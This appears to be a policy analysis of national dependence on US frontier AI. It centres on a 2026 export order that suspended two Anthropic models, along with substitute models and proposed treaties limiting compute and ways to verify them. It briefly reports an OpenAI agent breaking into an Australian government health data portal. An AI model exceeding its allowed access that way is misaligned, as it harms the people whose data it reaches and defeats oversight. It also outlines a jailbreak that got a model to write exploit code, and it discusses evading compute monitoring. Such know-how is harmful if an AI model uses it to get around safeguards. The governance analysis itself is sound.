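Leicht co-wrote a report on promoting American AI exports and openly prefers American suppliers to Chinese ones. But the argument doesn't depend on trusting Washington, because two of the three risks involve a supplier deliberately restricting its customers.

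In June 2026 a US order led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users. Brookings takes this as a warning that a dependent state can lose practical control over its own infrastructure. It recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool computing power and research rather than try to match the United States or China. It wants them to concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, where a buyer may care more about who controls the product than about its price.

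The money would come partly from public purchasing. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing 1% of that would create €20 billion of demand annually. By comparison, the EU's current tender for large AI computing centres offers up to €10 billion in public funds. Brookings admits that the whole effort would need several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national programmes could plausibly provide tens of billions. It also expects the United States to resist, perhaps by attaching new conditions to chip licences.

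Both sides reject self-sufficiency, expect to keep buying American technology, and want a weaker model as a backup. They disagree about public purchasing. Brookings wants governments to commit in advance to buying from the coalition, which is close to the protectionism that Leicht thinks would leave businesses and ministries with poor tools. Brookings reduces this problem by choosing sectors where American companies are less established, but a hospital could still have to buy a worse system.

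If open-weight models stay close behind the frontier, a cut-off does less damage and importing becomes safer, but paying extra for the best models also becomes less urgent. Leicht doubts that Chinese developers will keep publishing strong models once other countries depend on them. Brookings would keep open-weight models as a fallback, and those already published would continue to work even if their developers stopped releasing new ones.

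Neither proposal does much to reduce dependence on Nvidia's chips. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings suggests as a starting point for the coalition, plans to train its models on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. India's programme is closer to Leicht's advice because it subsidises local developers without closing the market to American ones. It depends on Nvidia just as heavily.

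## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models

On the evening of 12 June 2026, all foreign users lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the newest AI models from the San Francisco developer Anthropic. The US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners without a licence. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. Unlike the chip rules, which have tiers and exemptions, the order initially treated close allies and adversaries the same way.

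### Bargaining over Mythos before the order

Anthropic unveiled an early version of Mythos in April 2026 and described it as better than most humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It kept the model off general sale and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before others had similar tools. Most of the first partners were American, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also got access. AISI found that Mythos was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

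The EU had to ask for access. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would secure access if necessary once it could enforce the EU's AI Act in August, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May and that Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Glasswing within days. The two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

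Until 12 June, the EU was negotiating with a company and could use its market and its regulator as leverage. After that, it had to negotiate with the US government. ENISA probably lost only an offer of access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists the agency among the bodies the order cut off, but an ENISA official had said in early June that it did not yet have active access (Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*).

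### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Amazon researchers then reported a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

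The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

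In a letter on 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted a list of named partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He left the restrictions on Fable unchanged and reserved the right to alter the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promises the US government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for its testing.

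Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. The legal restriction on Mythos 5 had also ended, but that model returned only to approved American organisations, according to the technology news site Techzine. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over access for its foreign partners.

### The government's reasons and its legal authority

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global (2026)). The administration also said that Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's warning seriously.

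The general fear of foreign misuse was reasonable. In 2025 hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used one of its earlier models to attack about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that the hackers worked through ordinary commercial accounts. A ban on Chinese users alone would have done little to stop people who hide their identity, which partly explains why the order covered all foreigners.

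The evidence about this particular jailbreak was weaker. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. Earlier in the year, the administration had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so some people were bound to suspect retaliation. But a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved Fable's release days before the order, which makes retaliation seem less likely.

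BIS can send a company an "is-informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for the June 2026 order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a BIS regulation covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Because the regulation concerns only certain countries, it is an awkward basis for an order that covers all foreigners, including Canadians.

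A more basic doubt is whether letting a foreigner query a model counts as an export. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The January 2025 control on model weights did not cover remote use either, and the remote access bill still before Congress suggests that BIS lacked the power to restrict it.

US rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone using Fable never sees its weights or code. The government could reply that foreign laboratories train their own models on huge numbers of answers from American ones, which is called *distillation*. The essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because the same rules exempt compiled programs even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from them.

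An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. Kessler has since told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models. The legal doubts were of little practical use to a foreign government, because a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the order lasted.

### Why no state could evade the order

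Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of Anthropic's models stay on servers the company controls, mostly in the United States, and only access to them crosses borders. This leaves nothing to smuggle. Diverted chips keep working in their new data centre, but a ministry with a Fable account loses the model when Anthropic cuts off access.

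If the ban had cut off only foreigners, individuals might have got round it by borrowing an American's account, but the worldwide shutdown cut off American accounts too. A state could still try to steal the models' weights, but that would not help a hospital that had lost its software on Friday evening.

The complete absence of evasion does not show whether foreign governments accepted the order, because only Anthropic had to comply with it. The governments had no instructions to obey or break, but they could protest, negotiate or find a substitute.

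### What governments did

**Britain** asked for an exemption, and the prime minister's office lobbied the White House for several days. But a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, and American officials indicated that any relaxation would probably apply to everyone (City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). The government was mild in public. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that Britain was in touch with Washington, and that it was not for her to discuss American export decisions (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

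The minister also cited £1.6 billion for British AI, but none of it was a response to the order. The £500 million investment fund for British AI firms launched in April, and the French Treasury (DG Trésor) dates the £1.1 billion hardware plan to 8 June, four days before the letter.

Britain then lost the pre-release access to models that it had kept even under the June order. AISI had tested both Fable and Mythos before they came out, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September. Bloomberg reported that the administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities considered them secure. Washington reversed this in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. A Reuters report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), describes the earlier instruction as a request, so the companies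 may have had no legal duty to follow it.

**The European Union** protested openly. Regnier said on 14 June that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, repeated her complaint about the January 2025 chip caps almost word for word (The Star 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*).

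The Commission also opened talks with the White House. In September ENISA began testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). The Commission's new enforcement powers had begun in August, as Regnier had warned, but they can't be the only reason for the testing, because Anthropic had made its offer at the end of May. The Commission is now building a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. It should make a supplier's security conditions easier to meet next time.

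**Canada** took the order as a reason to buy from more suppliers. The prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 14 June that nobody had done anything wrong, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026)). He announced no funding in those remarks.

At their summit in France that week, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. A scheme limited to the G7 would include Japan but leave out South Korea and India. All three lost Fable on the same evening as everyone else. They had started national AI programmes before June, so continued spending on those programmes would be poor evidence that they were responding to the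 order.

The Decoder reports that some European researchers wanted massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Brookings argued that the order damaged Washington's own campaign to export American AI by treating allies as adversaries.

Close relations with Washington did not exempt countries from the June order, but they may have helped afterwards. Britain regained early access to new models within weeks of losing it, while the EU took about three months to get a model that Anthropic had already offered. The comparison is imperfect, because Britain's AISI also had expertise that the developers valued, and the EU's ENISA had to set up secure access from scratch.

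### How good are the substitutes?

During the 18 days, most customers could switch to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 or to a model from another American company, because the order covered only two models. A government worried about a wider ban would need a model it can run itself.

The strongest candidate arrived in July. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights by the end of that month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested its hacking ability. Woodward and Rogoyski give these results:

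| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Flaws in a browser component, out of 41, that let the model run its own code | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was well behind in July, but not by years. In April, the early Mythos had completed AISI's 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between one success and three could easily be chance. The gap on the browser test is much clearer.

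These tests measure how well models can attack, but most governments want models for defence and ordinary office work. Woodward and Rogoyski think that sorting security alerts, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first often don't require a frontier model. The evaluators also switched off the closed models' safeguards, but a foreign company that uses Fable gets the safeguarded version, which passes many cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. For some cybersecurity work, Kimi K3 may be as useful to a foreign defender as the model they lost access to under the order.

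But Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI chips to run it. Poland had about 5,000 advanced chips in early 2025, so even a country far from the frontier could find enough for a few copies, if it had suitable machines and was willing to take them from other work. Supporting a whole civil service would take many more chips.

Open weights also carry political risks. In July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and China could stop its companies from publishing new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend storing the weights on domestic servers rather than renting the model from a cloud company. In the Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko warned against relying on Chinese models and proposed a British one that he said would cost millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. At that price, it would be a backup for particular tasks and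 could not replace Mythos.

### Could a guarantee survive a security order?

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to combine several protections. Governments would negotiate standing assurances from Washington that include published criteria for restrictions, prior consultation, exemptions for allies and a remedy if access stops. Important organisations would use at least two suppliers, preferably from different leading states, keep an open-weight model on domestic hardware and regularly practise switching to it. They estimate that domestic capacity to run models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, while a single frontier training run may soon cost over a billion.

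Here is how each protection might have performed on 12 June:

| Protection | Likely effect on 12 June | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with Anthropic requiring notice | Little or none | The company must obey US law first |
| Exemption promised by Washington | Access for named agencies, if Anthropic could already identify their staff | Washington can withdraw it |
| Second American supplier | Service continues on another model | The same government can restrict both |
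| Open-weight model on domestic hardware | Service continues at lower quality | Chips, staff and the model's future versions |

GPS shows why allies might not trust a promise alone. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. But Europe could afford to build an equivalent to GPS, and it has no comparable way to build a rival to Mythos.

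A promise from Washington would also have to bind the officials who write is-informed letters. Kessler told Congress that these letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, which normally review export licences. The Commerce Department could therefore override an assurance that American diplomats had negotiated in good faith, without consulting them. An act of Congress would be stronger, but it would almost certainly contain an exception for national security, which was the basis for the June order.

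Advance notice would be hard to get for the same reason. Officials who believe hackers can already misuse a model won't agree to leave it running for 30 days while allies make other plans.

An exemption for a short list of foreign agencies is more realistic. Part of the problem on 12 June was that Anthropic could not tell its users apart. Two weeks later Lutnick could exempt named organisations because the company was able to restore service to them alone. If Anthropic had already verified the staff of ENISA or Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Lutnick could have exempted them in the first letter without reopening the model to unverified users. He might still have refused, but he could not have called the exemption impractical. Such a list would not help the companies and hospitals that use the same models.

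Allies could also make a cut-off more harmful to the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest tying model access to the supply of goods that the United States needs, such as Dutch lithography machines. The British minister made a similar point when she told the Lords that Britain should offer technologies that "no one else can live without". In the earlier worked example, this would increase what the leading state loses if it breaks its side of the deal. It would work better in a commercial dispute than when the United States sincerely fears foreign spies. No ally is publicly known to have made such a threat in June.

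Narayan, who had just won back Britain's early access, was careful not to call it permanent. He told Bloomberg that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" about that, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain had lost the access through what was reportedly a request to the companies, which a guarantee against new licence requirements would not have covered. Any useful guarantee would also have to cover future models. By the time ENISA could test Mythos 5, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to its approved partners.

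## Proposed treaties that would limit frontier computing in every country

Every arrangement so far has left the United States and China free to build whatever AI they like. Some researchers want a treaty that would limit them and every other country. No such treaty exists, but several drafts are detailed enough to show what weaker states would have to accept.

This section compares three proposals from the position of a state with data centres but no frontier laboratory, such as India or Poland. The first would halt frontier training worldwide under American and Chinese supervision. The second would allow sales of advanced chips only to states that accept safeguards. The third would have mid-sized economies develop frontier AI together and would not limit computing.

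### A halt led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They fear that *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods.

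The proposed limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Members would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and supervise runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also ban further training above 10^23 operations for models that existed before the treaty. The main limit is well below the frontier, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

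These limits would affect many developers that are far from the frontier. At the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, the 4,096 H100s available to India's Sarvam AI would reach 10^23 operations in about seven hours and 10^24 in under three days. Sarvam could keep running its existing models but would have little room to train better ones.

Members would also have to put every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and around seven of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do as much arithmetic. The American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies is far higher, at 750 H100s. A ministry that kept the open-weight model Kimi K3 as a backup, on the 64 chips its developer recommends, would almost certainly have to house them in a monitored facility.

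Each member would have 120 days to find its clusters and move them into declared facilities. It would then update its register every 90 days and ask permission before moving any AI chips. It would have to show inspectors all the code and data for supervised training runs. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each run in writing, on site, so an Indian company could not train a medium-sized model without a Chinese official's consent. Members would also ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

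The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, and each would have a veto. They could add other states with leverage over AI development, or invite states to discussions without giving them a vote. Amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on them, so an ordinary member might acquire obligations it had never accepted. It could suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years.

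A member country could leave the treaty on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During those 12 months, it would have to give up or disable all its covered clusters and its advanced chipmaking machines, including any it had bought before joining.

Members would refuse by default to sell AI chips, or the machines to make them, to a state that never joined. That state could still rent monitored chips in member states, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could stop this too. If it trained a model above the limits without permission, members would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence. They could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes.

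A treaty doesn't normally bind states that have not joined it, so for those states the limits would be imposed terms backed by force. Scher and colleagues reply that no state can be exempt, because a single superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. That argument is strong if they are right about the danger, but it also means that states could not safely refuse to sign. Their signatures would then be closer to agreement under threat than to negotiated agreement.

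### Chips for states that accept safeguards

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" based on the export rules of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supplier states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively, because they control production.

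The agreement would develop in four steps. Suppliers would first give each advanced chip a unique number and record its owner in a registry. They would then document every transfer and audit a random sample. Later chips would carry security features, such as a way to check their location remotely. In the last step, suppliers would start withholding chips from states that had stayed outside the agreement.

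A country buying chips would have to regulate frontier training and let the agency monitor its compliance. Regulating frontier training is little burden for a country that has none. Tracking chips would be harder for a government like Malaysia's, whose trade minister admitted that the government did not know who was importing them.

Belfield's proposal is much less restrictive than the draft halt. It sets no ceiling on a compliant state's computing power, and a state that failed an assessment could be reassessed once it complied. But the proposal doesn't specify how the agency would vote on safeguards or how a member could leave. One possible security feature would make a chip stop working unless another party kept renewing its permission. A state that quarrelled with its suppliers could then lose the chips it already had as well as future deliveries.

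Belfield expects some resentment of a system that divides states into classes, and names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might object. The UAE has since obtained better access through investment and military support. A common standard would have made that access harder to justify, because the United States could not have rewarded a useful partner whose controls fell short of it. The United States might therefore dislike the agreement as much as the buyers would.

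### Joint development by mid-sized economies

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries with good researchers but too little money or computing power to build a frontier model alone should build one together. The memo comes from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and a group of mostly European and Canadian institutions. Its plan goes further than the coalition Brookings recommends, which would not try to match the United States or China.

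Members would contribute money, computing time, data or staff. In return they would get guaranteed access to the models, perhaps in proportion to what they put in. The founders would decide how voting works and whether to license or publish the models. States that stayed out would face no penalty, but they would continue to depend on American or Chinese systems.

The obvious difficulty is scale. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion by 2028 and a single leading training run $6.6 billion, though they warn that such projections are unreliable. They count on five planned EU sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each. Even if each chip had the computing power of three H100s, 500,000 of them would equal 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship more than fifteen times that much computing power in 2026.

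They would pursue new methods instead of matching American spending. They also hope to attract researchers home, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This might produce a useful model, but the project would still depend on American chips, as the memo concedes in its notes. Washington could therefore stop it with an export rule.

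### How the proposals compare

| For a state with data centres but no frontier laboratory | Draft halt (Scher and colleagues) | Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Joint development (Abecassis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it give up? | Training above 10^24 operations, unsupervised use of clusters above 16 H100s, and some research | Freedom to run large data centres without safeguards and monitoring | An agreed share of money, computing time, data or staff |
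| What does it get? | Supervised use of chips, easier purchases, and protection from superintelligence built elsewhere | Imports of advanced chips in large quantities | Guaranteed access to jointly built models |
| Does it have a vote? | No, unless the United States and China add it to the Council | Not specified | Probably, but the founders decide how |
| Can it leave? | Yes, on 12 months' notice and without its clusters | Not specified | Not specified |
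| What happens if it refuses? | No new chips, possible sanctions, and force if it appears to seek superintelligence | No large imports of advanced chips | Continued dependence on foreign models |

The first and third proposals are incompatible, because a frontier project would exceed the 10^24 limit within hours or days. But the joint project could still matter to treaty negotiations, because countries with a serious developer of their own would have something to give up, and the United States and China would have more reason to offer them a vote.

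The terms of exit also affect whether a state complies. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that members are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty. Finke proposes limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could still react if an outsider began to catch up.

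Under the draft halt, a dissatisfied state might prefer to cheat quietly, because it would lose all its large clusters if it left. Scher and colleagues propose such harsh terms because a state that could leave with its hardware might join, buy chips while in good standing, and then race ahead. Finke's approach would suit non-leading states better, and a fixed term would also let them bargain again, as the nuclear treaty's 25-year limit did.

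### Which checks need the host's cooperation?

If outsiders could verify a treaty on their own, the host state's consent would matter much less. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes methods that countries can use from outside, such as satellites, from inspections that the host must allow and mechanisms in the hardware. Scher and colleagues rate how useful many methods would be for international verification at different cluster sizes, but they base these ratings on judgement rather than tests.

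| Method | Does it need the host's cooperation? | Smallest cluster for which they rate it "very useful" |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | No | 10,000 H100s |
| Electricity monitoring | For meter readings, but not for power lines visible from above | 10,000 H100s |
| Sales records of chip and server makers | Mostly no, because the makers are in a few countries | 16 H100s |
| Whistleblowers | No, though the host can protect or punish them | 16 H100s |
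| Inspections | Yes | 100 H100s |
| Compulsory reports by owners | Yes | 16 H100s |

The rating for sales records looks optimistic, given how many of Megaspeed's chips Nvidia could not account for.

Outsiders can therefore find very large sites without help, but those sites are far above the treaty's limits. At the assumed speed, 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 operations in 12 days, and 100 H100s, which would have cost roughly $3 million in 2025, reach it in about four months. A company could buy 100 without its government noticing, and the government would need its own police, customs records and inspectors to find them.

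After finding the chips, inspectors would also have to find out what they are used for. A satellite can show that a building is a data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues suggest three measures that require access to the building: installing cameras, stationing inspectors there and rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Inspectors with this access could also require slow connections between chips, because today's training methods need much faster ones than ordinary use does.

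Governments, including powerful ones, have often refused such access. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections for biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets.

Monitoring and a remote switch built into every chip at the factory could eventually let a supplier enforce some limits without entering the host country, reducing the need for that country's consent. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms strong enough to resist tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop. Millions of older chips would still lack them.

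Such a switch would also give states much less reason to own their chips, because owners would be nearly as exposed as Anthropic's foreign customers were in June. Buyers might accept the switch if several governments had to agree to its use, but not if Washington alone controlled it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that verification would be easier if computing were concentrated in fewer places, both within each country and internationally. Inspectors would have fewer sites to watch, but many of the governments now building national data centres would have to give them up.

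### Could the leading states simply impose limits?

Some argue that because few companies make advanced chips, their memory and the machines that print them, a state that needs new chips every few years would have to accept the conditions attached to them. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends preserving this concentration so that governments can still restrain AI later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise proposes basing a global "pause button" on chips, computing clusters and supply chains.

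But most of these suppliers are outside the leading states, so the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have to enforce the limits too. The Dutch government already opposes American attempts to override its export policy. Taiwan's position is especially awkward because China, which claims the island, would sit on the Council. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the rules through a separate arrangement, as it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

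Refusing to sell new chips also leaves existing ones in place. If about 18% of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States and China, as the customs data suggest, the equivalent of about 3 million H100s is already in other countries. Many of these chips belong to American cloud companies, but a few thousand would be enough to exceed the treaty's main limit in days.

A successful halt would weaken the suppliers' leverage. If nobody could train stronger models, a state's old chips would lose value more slowly, and it could refuse the suppliers' terms until those chips wore out. The suppliers could impose their terms most easily before the halt began, when states still wanted to keep up.

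### Rival suppliers and hidden sites

Critics of imposed limits expect states to buy chips elsewhere or hide the ones they have. Whether they can buy elsewhere depends mainly on China. If China enforced the limits alongside the United States, a state that refused them would have no other large supplier. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. Chinese chips would then remain an alternative, though Huawei has too few to replace Nvidia's for any large buyer.

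Hidden sites are a more serious problem, because a ban on training would make unmonitored chips valuable. Southeast Asian companies diverted chips for profit even when their own countries could buy plenty, so a fairer treaty would not remove the profit motive. Belfield described diversion as relatively small in 2024, but by Epoch AI's estimates it has grown considerably since.

Better training methods would make hiding easier over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, 37 H100s could do what 1,000 do now. They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, but research is even harder to monitor from outside. Each member would need a domestic agency to keep track of researchers and punish violations.

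Supporters of a halt can reply that secrecy is expensive and that a hidden project needs skilled people, any of whom might report it. The draft offers whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation. These protections would probably deter a company more than a government with loyal staff and a military site. A determined state could probably hide a small cluster for some time, so the treaty would work best if few states wanted to hide one. Coe and Vaynman found the same about nuclear weapons.

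### Would sharing the benefits buy consent?

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to attract states behind the frontier by sharing AI resources and technology with them. Some of these proposals would also require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. In the earlier worked example, sharing benefits would give a state more to lose if it broke the terms.

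The benefits could also help a state build what the treaty forbids, as Canada's reactor did in India. Scher and colleagues try to limit this risk by treating chips and chipmaking machines differently. Members could normally buy chips from each other, because chips become obsolete within a few years. The United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines, because a state could join the treaty, build its own chip industry and then leave.

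That is sensible for the supplier, but most of the benefits members received would be ones a supplier could stop. The June order has given governments a reason to value such benefits less. A supplier could instead offer access to finished models, which spreads less capability than chips do, but the supplier can end that access even faster.

Scher and colleagues mention one option that would give other states more bargaining power. The United States and China could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if either power left the treaty. But both powers would have to trust the host, and the UAE's experience of war suggests that some locations would be hard to protect.

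### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China are far from agreeing to such a treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits "as being a trap". The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Talks about an emergency channel resumed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic unveiled Mythos.

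President Trump and President Xi's summit in Washington in late September ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). It did set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share, according to the Greek site InfoCom (*ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

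The next exchange was due by November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later the talks were still pending, and neither side had said who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government appears to have since confirmed that the November exchange took place or published any result.

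Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to require AI companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, the former US official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. The six-stage plan that Scher and colleagues attach to their draft puts secure communication in the second stage and negotiations on limiting training in the third.

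Other governments do not appear to have complained publicly about being left out of the dialogue between Washington and Beijing. They may not object, because it has set no limits on them and a warning system between the two countries could make everyone safer. But some already have a direct interest in what the dialogue covers. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its government health data portals. Nothing announced so far would oblige Washington or Beijing to warn Australia about any similar incident.
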